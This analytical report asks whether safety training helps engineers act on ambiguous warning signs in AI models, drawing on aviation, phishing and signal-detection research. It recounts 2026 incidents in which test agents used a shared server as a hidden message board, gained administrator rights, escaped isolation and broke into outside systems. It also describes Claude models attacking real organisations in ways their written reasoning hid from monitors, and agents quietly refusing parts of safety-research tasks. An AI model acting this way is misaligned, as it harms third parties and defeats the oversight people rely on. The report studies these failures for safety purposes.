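# Does safety training change how engineers respond to ambiguous warning signs in AI models?

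## What a warning sign is, and the four steps from seeing it to acting on it

In this report, "safety training" means instruction or practice that teaches people, mainly the engineers who train and test AI models, to recognise danger and respond to it. Pilots and surgical teams receive similar training. Elsewhere in AI, the phrase usually means training a model to behave safely. The question is whether safety training changes what engineers do when a model behaves oddly and nobody yet knows why, as happened at several AI companies in 2025 and 2026.

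An ambiguous warning sign is an observation that could have either a harmless or a dangerous explanation when someone first sees it.

An engineer is training a model to write computer code, which an automatic test suite grades. The score has risen by about a point a day for two weeks, then it jumps from 61 to 88 overnight. A colleague may have fixed a fault in the grader, which had been marking correct answers wrong. Or the model may have found a way to pass the tests without solving the problems, in which case every further hour of training strengthens the habit.

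In the other example, the engineer is reading the log of an agent, an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running code. The agent updated a software library, as it was asked to, but also wrote a small text file in a folder outside the project. The file may be an ordinary temporary file, which programs often leave behind, or it may hold a password that the agent came across and saved where a later run could use it.

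Management researchers have a near-identical term, the "ambiguous threat". Harvard Medical School's *Ambiguous Threats*, an account of a workshop on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, defines it as "something that might or might not cause serious harm". A piece of foam had struck the shuttle seconds into its launch, and the workshop discussed whether this had looked like a danger to the mission or like routine maintenance for the next flight. *Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, 2006) uses the same case to examine how group dynamics and organisational culture can weaken a response. The danger was clear only after the shuttle broke up, so any fair judgement of the people involved has to start from what they could know during the flight.

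### The four steps

Between a dangerous sign and a response to it lie four steps, and training could in principle change something at each.

| Step | In the case of the unrequested file | What training could change |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The engineer registers that the file is there | Which logs people read, and what they look for |
| Interpreting | The engineer decides what the file probably is | Knowledge of how models misbehave, and the habit of checking a harmless explanation before accepting it |
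| Reporting | The engineer tells someone else | Knowledge of whom to tell, and practice in raising a concern that may turn out wrong |
| Action by the organisation | Someone with authority investigates, or stops or changes the work | How managers receive reports; probably very little if only the engineers take the course |

Escalation means passing a report to someone with the authority to stop or change the work. Reporting a warning sign to a colleague at the next desk is easy, but it may not lead to any action.

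Other fields divide the process in similar ways. The psychologists Latané and Darley, whose work is summarised in EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, proposed that a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency and then accept personal responsibility for doing something. The responsibility step matters for engineers too, because someone who reads the file correctly may still assume that whoever runs the agent has already seen it. In the four-step scheme, that is a failure to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used research on human cognition to list five functions for nuclear power plants: detecting and noticing, understanding, decisionmaking, action and teamwork. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) sets out seven stages for handling near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not,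 often by luck. The stages are based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites and are meant to help a site find where its own handling of near misses is weak.

A simple model shows why the weak link matters so much:

P(response) = P(notice) × P(interpret correctly, if noticed) × P(report, if so interpreted) × P(action, if reported)

The formula covers signs that really are dangerous. Each factor is the probability that such a sign passes one step, given that it passed the steps before. As an invented example, suppose the four factors are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.05. Out of 100 dangerous signs, engineers notice 50, read 20 of those correctly and report 10, and the organisation acts on 5.

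Now suppose a very good course raises noticing from 0.5 to 0.8. The organisation then acts on 8 signs in 100. It would have acted on 10 if it had left the engineers alone and made sure that it acted on every report. Even perfect noticing would only bring the figure to 10, because the other three factors multiply to 0.10. If action were 0.1 instead of 0.5, perfect noticing would bring it to only 2. Raising each of the four original factors by a fifth would roughly double the original result, from 5 in 100 to just over 10.

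The model is crude because it follows one engineer, whereas several may see the same log. In the invented example, each engineer has a 0.10 chance of making a report. If three engineers looked independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. But colleagues are seldom independent, since they share assumptions and each may be waiting for another to speak. The model also leaves out harmless signs. An engineer who reported every odd line in every log would miss nothing but would overwhelm the people who read the reports. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity (how well someone tells real signs from harmless ones) from threshold (how much evidence they need before calling something a warning sign).

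The steps also affect one another, and there is some evidence of this from aviation. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) studied transcripts from 172 accidents, most of which destroyed or badly damaged the aircraft. In all but two, at least one member of the flight crew had voiced a concern about a hazard. On one flight that stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light. Where crews listened poorly, concerns also made up a smaller share of the conversation, which suggests that poor listening, the last step, can discourage speaking up, the step before it. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis that analysed 412 incidents, found that listening to concerns helped teams regain their understanding of the situation, which made the incidents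 less severe.

We shouldn't expect engineers to speak up as often as those pilots did. Noort and colleagues report that people in earlier research typically voiced about 44% of their concerns, which is a different measure from the share of accidents in which anyone spoke. They argue that mortal danger pushes people to speak. An engineer looking at a strange file is in no personal danger and can easily put off dealing with it. The narrower finding, that a report can reach the right person and still change nothing, does carry over to engineers.

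### Awareness courses and practice

The term "safety training" covers both awareness courses and practice-based training. An awareness course conveys information, typically through a yearly online module with slides or a video and a short quiz. In practice-based training, people rehearse the response and get feedback, as in a flight simulator or a fire drill. In an awareness course, AI engineers might learn that models sometimes cheat on their tests and how to contact the safety team. In a practice session, they might each read twenty logs from old training runs, a few of which contain a real fault, decide which ones they would report and to whom, and then go through the answers.

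Some evidence suggests that practice may work better. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* describes a review in which Burke and colleagues graded workplace safety training by how much the trainee takes part. They ranked lectures, videos and pamphlets lowest, feedback and interactive computer instruction in the middle, and hands-on practice highest. They estimated that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging, but their results for how safely people then worked were mixed.

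*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) examined the same comparison and was more cautious. According to Safety+Health's *How effective is OHS training on worker behavior, health?*, the review's 22 studies were too few to show whether one highly engaging session works better than one less engaging session. Feedback is also harder to give in AI work, because it requires an instructor who knows the right answer, and nobody has worked out the right answer for some of the odd things models do.

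### Four outcomes a study can measure

"The training worked" can mean at least four things: that trainees liked the course (reactions), that they know more than they did (learning), that they behave differently at work (behaviour), or that the organisation avoided some harm (results). Training researchers call these Kirkpatrick's four levels. *Training Theory Program Design and Evaluation* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychology, describes the links between these levels as weak.

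What trainees think of a course, and what they know and can do at the end of it, correlate only weakly with their later behaviour on the job. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Liking a course correlated with later behaviour at 0.07, and knowledge measured straight after the course at 0.11. Skill demonstrated at the end of the course and trainees' opinion of how useful the course would be each correlated at 0.18.

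The last figure is surprising because people's ratings of how useful a course would be predicted their behaviour better than tests of what they had learned. Alliger and colleagues suggest that when trainees rate usefulness, they also consider whether their job will let them use what they know. For example, an engineer can pass a quiz on how models cheat and then return to a deadline that leaves no time to read logs. The correlations are weak partly because a study may test one skill in the classroom and rate something else on the job. When both measures closely matched the course content, correlations averaged 0.16, which is still low but higher than the average of 0.04 when one of them did not.

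Organisations mostly measure trainees' reactions, the outcome that predicts least. In industry figures from the mid-1990s that Alliger and colleagues cite, companies asked for reactions to over 90% of courses, tested knowledge after about a third, checked behaviour at work after about a tenth, and almost never looked at results.

Security training has the same gap between knowledge and behaviour. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and expressed the effects as *d*, the difference training makes in units of the normal spread between people. For knowledge, attitudes and similar measures, *d* was 1.02, which is large. For behaviour it was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval is wide enough to include both no effect and a substantial one, so it does not establish the "clear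 inability of current training approaches to change behaviour" that Prümmer and colleagues conclude. The studies also measured behaviour in different ways, with some counting clicks on phishing emails (fraudulent messages that try to trick the reader) and others relying on what people said about themselves, as Prümmer explains in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog.

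Training can also improve behaviour without visibly reducing harm. Robson and colleagues concluded that training improved how safely people worked but had inconsistent effects on their health. In the four-step model, more engineers may report warning signs after training, but the harm will still occur if nobody acts on their reports.

*Effectiveness of training in organizations*, a large review by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, found almost identical average effects at all four levels, with *d* between 0.60 and 0.63. These averages seem to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible. Training of many kinds can tend to help on each measure even if the courses that taught people most were not the ones that changed their behaviour. The average for results also rests on 26 estimates, compared with 234 for learning, and researchers may well have measured results mainly where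 they were easy to see. The review covered job training in general, much of which teaches skills people use every day, whereas a dangerous sign in a model may come up once a year.

### Trials, surveys and incident reports

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the training. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in most other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the training. This works well for common events, such as phishing emails, but badly for rare ones. If one engineer in a hundred encounters a dangerous sign each year, a year-long trial with 200 engineers split evenly would produce, on average, one such sign in each group, which is too few to show whether the training made a difference.

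In a survey, researchers ask people about their training and their experience, usually once. Surveys can cover thousands of workers cheaply, but they cannot easily separate the effect of training from other differences between those workers. *Impact of personal protective equipment in preventing occupational injuries*, which drew largely on surveys of this type, pooled six studies and found that the odds of injury were 81% higher among workers without safety training. (The paper's statement that they were about two and a half times as likely to be injured does not fit that figure.) Training may have prevented injuries, but employers who pay for training may also buy better equipment and keep safer sites. If employers instead train mainly the people in the most dangerous jobs, a survey will make training look less effective than it is.

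An incident report describes one event in detail, often including who saw what, whom they told and what happened next. It can show which step failed better than a trial or survey can. But incident reports have no comparison group, and events get into them because something went wrong. Noort and colleagues deliberately left out normal flights and close calls, so their transcripts cannot show how often a first officer spoke up, the captain listened and the plane landed safely. They could at least work from accident investigators' published findings, whereas an AI company often chooses which of its own incidents to describe and how much to tell.

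## What happened when staff saw warning signs at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. People at OpenAI had come across odd behaviour by the agents at least three times in the previous seven weeks. The company has since published enough for an outsider to reconstruct those occasions step by step, though not always through to the end.

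### OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments without internet access and intended each agent to work alone. It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

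The trouble began earlier, during training, when an agent could not get a file it needed for its task on 12 May. It left a note on an internal server from which agents download software, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. Each note on its own would have looked much like the unrequested text file in the earlier example.

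According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not say which team it was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whom it told. The team may have attributed what it saw to a quirk of one training run, or it may have told someone who did nothing.

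The next sign came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines on a network for ways in. Within the day or soon after, responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

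OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but it may be that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so an alert about hacking could easily look like part of a normal test. If most alerts from such tests are harmless, a sensible responder will want more evidence before stopping one. But the agents were probing OpenAI's own network as well as their assigned target, and agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages, neither of which fits a normal test well. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before.

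Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it became unavailable. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer. A rebuilt server was online about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

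The repair was quick and thorough. Yet the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, and did not see the significance of agents communicating with one another. An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June, only eight days before. Training more engineers to spot a message board would have made little difference, because two groups had already spotted it and the information had not reached the people deciding what to do.

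The responders treated the event as a security problem, and that shaped what they fixed. A security specialist who finds an unauthorised account will find and fix the flaw that allowed it. A specialist in alignment, the study of how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, would also ask why isolated agents were cooperating and whether they would do it again. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Rebuilding the server happened to wipe the message board, but by 8 July the agents had created another one and regained internet access. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

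OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Apparently nobody yet suspected that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the server's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of an intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

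OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and they differ on how far it was at fault. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have", and lists weaknesses in escalating early warning signs among the causes. It also discloses that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company had made the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened.

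Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining part of what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

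They also found agents that joined the attack even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it lay outside their task. OpenAI quotes one example: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A port sweep during a hacking test could be harmless, but that sentence is much harder to explain away. How ambiguous the sign was therefore depended partly on which records people read. The responders started from a network alert in June and from a broken server in July.

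The independent report cannot confirm what OpenAI's staff saw or decided, because the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope, and its three authors did not see the company's report before publication. The accounts of late May, 27 June and 5–6 July therefore come only from OpenAI. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge having worried that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in. According to a New York Times article quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees e-mailed warnings about monitoring, which executives ignored. OpenAI's account does not mention these employees.

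### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI dealt with a warning that did reach the people in charge. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It could also encourage anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

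OpenAI described its decision in a post-mortem the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Before the launch, some expert testers who tried the model by hand had said it "felt" slightly off. But the model had scored well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it, and later called this the wrong decision.

In this case people noticed something and reported it, but the weak step was interpreting it. Some testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it. Decision-makers had to weigh vague unease about tone, which could easily be a matter of taste, against good numbers.

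The user feedback was also weaker evidence than it seemed. People often enjoy being agreed with, so a model may get better ratings because it agrees too much. The testers may have been uncomfortable with the same change that users liked.

Training might have helped here, although nobody has tested this. A tester who knew what sycophancy looks like could have given the model ten false statements and counted how often it agreed. A result such as eight out of ten would have been much harder to overrule than a feeling. Still, the decision may have been less careless than it now appears. If testers have misgivings about almost every update, a company that waited until all of them were satisfied would rarely release anything. OpenAI does not report how often earlier misgivings had turned out to matter.

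### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents.

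According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company which provided the test environments, had left the connection open without either company knowing. In one incident, Claude got into a database and reached several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, it published malicious software on a public site, where it was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

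The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair but incomplete. Anthropic started looking without anyone accusing it, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected anything either.

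Finding the incidents took about a day once someone decided to look for them. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But in July Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs, far too many for engineers to read. At this scale, people's role in noticing problems is largely to decide what to search for and when. Teaching engineers to recognise an intrusion in a transcript helps only if something first leads them to open the right transcript.

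In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

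Anthropic's interpretation also changed. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because humans had given it false information and it believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable. By 9 September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

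It reached the new reading partly by experiment. If a false belief had caused the attack, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped it. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited what they saw:

- Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, behaved much the same when the signs of reality became clearer. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
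- An internal research model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July. In most of the reruns it continued, so the original outcome may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

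Anthropic now thinks that in July it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It attributes its first interpretation partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. Even so, specialists who knew the break-ins were real and had the transcripts initially settled on the more reassuring explanation. An on-call engineer has less information and no time for such experiments.

Automated monitors made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested new ones that read the models' reasoning. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its agents.

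### The partial refusal and the missing filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers of the company's models and discloses several failures in its safety processes. In one, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and the people running them didn't notice. A manual review found the refusals three days later, according to a news summary on Webull. The task seems to have involved looking for new ways to make models misaligned, judging from the section headings in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

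This kind of refusal is an ambiguous warning sign. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to produce misbehaviour for research can look harmful, so the agents may have been overcautious. The worry is that agents could hold back work on safety research without anyone realising. Either way, missing work is hard to notice when the rest of the output looks fine. Three days is still short compared with the months in the other Anthropic cases, and a person caught the problem by checking the work by hand.

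The Risk Report also disclosed a much longer lapse involving Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters meant to block help with making biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside workers rate and comment on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

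When a filter blocks nothing for months, users may be making no dangerous requests, or the filter may be off, and these look the same from the outside. No model had to behave oddly, so an engineer waiting for something unusual would have had nothing to notice. The engineer could have checked whether the filter was on by sending one test message that it should have blocked.

### METR's view of Anthropic's ability to detect danger

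In the same Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR assessed that judgement in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

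They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and that the company's checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks catch 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, a clean result lowers it to about 7%. In the second case, staff have learned very little from the clean result, but they may feel just as reassured when they next see something odd in a log.

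Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so they did not observe how staff handle alerts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed during Anthropic's review.

### What the company accounts leave out

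Readers now know how these cases ended. Axios' headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but the staff on call on 27 June could not have known that a breach would follow. Whether their advice was reasonable depends on how many similar alerts OpenAI's tests had produced and how many had turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published. If there had been 300 harmless alerts, stopping the test each time would have been impractical, but if there had been only two, letting this one continue looks careless.

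The companies also wrote most of the evidence themselves. Their accounts are more than public relations, since they include some embarrassing admissions, and Anthropic publicly corrected its own reading within six weeks. In October Anthropic also began to describe milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. But the accounts still leave things out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved and some of the detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

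Anthropic also describes its July review as "blameless", meaning that the aim is to find faults in the process without blaming individuals. This may well make employees more willing to speak openly, but it leaves outsiders knowing little about what any particular person saw or thought. Researchers most need that information to study how staff interpret warning signs.

Like the aviation transcripts, these cases leave out warning signs that staff handled well. If an engineer paused a training run, found a real problem and fixed it the same day, there was no incident to report. The cases therefore cannot show whether AI companies handle most warning signs badly.

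Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Anthropic's July account describes what safety training the staff had received. The on-call responders at OpenAI may have practised for such an event many times, or never, so these cases cannot show whether better training would have changed the advice on 27 June. They do suggest that training would have had the least chance to help with the Anthropic transcripts, because nobody was looking at them, whereas people had already noticed the message board.

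### Where each case broke down

| Case | What people saw or missed | What followed | Where it broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May 2026 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and disallowed internet access | The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board | Somewhere after noticing; the public record does not show where |
| OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and identified the message board | On-call staff advised against stopping the test | Interpreting, and escalation to the leaders who handled the July incident |
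| OpenAI, 5–6 July 2026 | Responders found that someone had taken control of a server | They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July | Interpreting: they fixed a security flaw but missed what the agents' cooperation meant |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | All four steps worked, but after the intrusion |
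| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI launched it because of good scores and user feedback | Interpreting, then action: nobody identified the fault, and the numbers outweighed the testers |
| Anthropic's test incidents, January 2026 onwards | Nobody saw the intrusions until the searches of July and August | Anthropic stopped the tests, then revised its first explanation in September | Noticing, and at first interpreting |
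| Claude's partial refusal | The people running the agents missed it | A manual review found it after three days | Noticing |
| Anthropic's missing filters, May 2025 to April 2026 | The filters were off for about eleven months, with no odd behaviour to give this away | Anthropic restored them and found no evidence of misuse | Noticing: there was no visible sign |

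## Noticing: what trials of security awareness training show

Some of the incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed for months. Teaching people what to look for seems an obvious remedy, and large trials of computer security training have tested that idea in ordinary workplaces. Many employers give staff a yearly course that covers phishing. They also send harmless imitation phishing emails and count how many people click the link. Fewer clicks after a course could mean that staff have better judgement, but there is another possible explanation.

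### Better judgement or more alarms

If engineers flag a larger share of dangerous transcripts after a safety course, they may have become better at telling dangerous transcripts from harmless ones, or they may be flagging more transcripts of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, distinguishes between these explanations.

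In this theory, each transcript arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Dangerous transcripts arouse more on average, but some harmless ones look strange and some dangerous ones look dull. The reader chooses a level of suspicion and flags every transcript above it. The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous transcripts that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless ones.

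Simple versions of the theory, such as the one in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of case and that both curves have the same width. Sensitivity is then the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reader who flags 84% of dangerous transcripts and 16% of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. A reader who flags both kinds equally often does no better than guessing and has a d′ of 0.

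The threshold comes from the same two numbers:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the reader misses dangerous transcripts at the same rate as they flag harmless ones. A positive c means they need more evidence to flag a transcript than they would at 0, and a negative c means they need less.

In this invented example, a team reads 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which are truly dangerous. The table shows the team's results before training and after two different courses.

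| | H | F | d′ | c | Dangerous transcripts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.067 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 5 | about 667 |
| After a course that only lowers the threshold | 0.77 | 0.227 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.7 | about 2,264 |
| After a course that raises sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.067 | 2.25 | 0.375 | 7.7 | about 667 |

(The counts are averages and use unrounded rates. In the last row c falls even though the team flags harmless transcripts as often as before. This is because c is a distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when the curves separate.)

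Both courses would get the same excellent result on a test that used only dangerous transcripts, but they leave different amounts of work for whoever checks what the team flagged. Before training, about one flagged transcript in 134 is dangerous. After the course that raises sensitivity it is one in 87, and after the course that lowers the threshold it is one in 294.

Lowering the threshold can still be worthwhile. In this example, engineers get about 584 more false alarms for each additional dangerous transcript they catch. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to check, that is roughly 97 hours of work. The extra work is justified if the transcript shows a model breaking into a real company, but not if the team already has more alerts than it can handle and responds by reading none of them properly.

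### Phishing in the laboratory

To calculate d′ and c, researchers need to know how people treat both harmless and dangerous emails, which is easiest to find out in an experiment. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis ran two such experiments, reported in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (2016). Participants saw emails online and either judged whether each was phishing or chose what to do with it. They behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because they were poor at telling phishing emails from harmless ones.

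People who expected worse consequences from a mistake were more cautious. Confident people told the emails apart better, but they were also more willing to treat an email as legitimate. These are only correlations, but they suggest that courses that raise people's confidence without improving their judgement might make them less careful.

Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024), in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, had 593 people sort emails before, during and after a practice session of 40 emails. Phishing made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the session, depending on the group. This share did not significantly affect how much people's ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails changed, but it strongly affected their threshold. The group that practised on a quarter phishing became slightly less inclined to call an email phishing, while the other two groups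 became more inclined to. Those two groups also became overconfident in their judgements.

Deducting a point for each wrong answer made no significant difference. Singh and colleagues tested the penalty in a second experiment with new participants instead of randomly assigning people to it, so this comparison is a little weaker than the one between the practice sessions.

An instructor can tell whether a practice session has made AI engineers better at spotting faulty logs only if the session also includes plenty of harmless logs and someone counts the false alarms. Instructors will be tempted to fill the session with faulty logs so that trainees have something to find. The trainees will probably flag more logs afterwards, and the instructor may take this for skill.

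Some evidence suggests that researchers can separate the two effects in a real workplace too. Martin (2019), in *Phishing in Dark Waters*, evaluated training at the Texas Department of Transportation and found that giving staff information made them less susceptible to phishing, but trying to frighten them did not. The information affected sensitivity and threshold differently. Trainees who liked the training and found it useful also benefited more. The result for usefulness fits the pooled studies by Alliger and colleagues, but in those studies liking a course predicted almost nothing. The Texas study was a quasi-experiment in which assignment to groups was not fully random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

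A good score on this type of test may not mean much outside it. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) gave the phishing task to people whose computers were already part of a long-term study of security habits. Scores correlated with people's stated security intentions, but not with whether malicious software, files or web addresses turned up on their computers. Malicious software can also reach computers by routes other than email, so the task may still measure something real. But a higher d′ after a course would not be enough to show that a company was safer.

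Sensitivity is also not obviously the better target. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) simulated the costs and benefits of measures against phishing. They estimated a greater net benefit from making people more cautious than from making them better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. I expect that result to depend heavily on the consequences of a false alarm. Someone who distrusts a genuine email may lose a minute or two, while an engineer who wrongly distrusts a training run may stop work that occupies thousands of processors.

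### When danger is rare

In the invented example, one transcript in a thousand is dangerous. That is close to the rate for breast cancer in Australia, about 115 cases per 100,000 according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

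People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In one artificial baggage-screening task described in the breast-screening paper, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when researchers cut the proportion of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. In professional settings, miss rates have reached 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

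Most of this seems to be a change in threshold. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that sensitivity fell slightly when targets were rare, an extremely small change compared with the shift in threshold. People could still tell a target from a harmless item almost as well, but they needed stronger evidence before calling something a target.

Suppose the invented team remembers everything from the course and its sensitivity stays at 1.5, but months of harmless transcripts push its threshold from 0.75 to 1.25. It would then find about 3 of the 10 dangerous transcripts instead of 5, and its false alarms would drop from 667 to about 227. The team's manager may well see this as an improvement, because the team would waste much less time.

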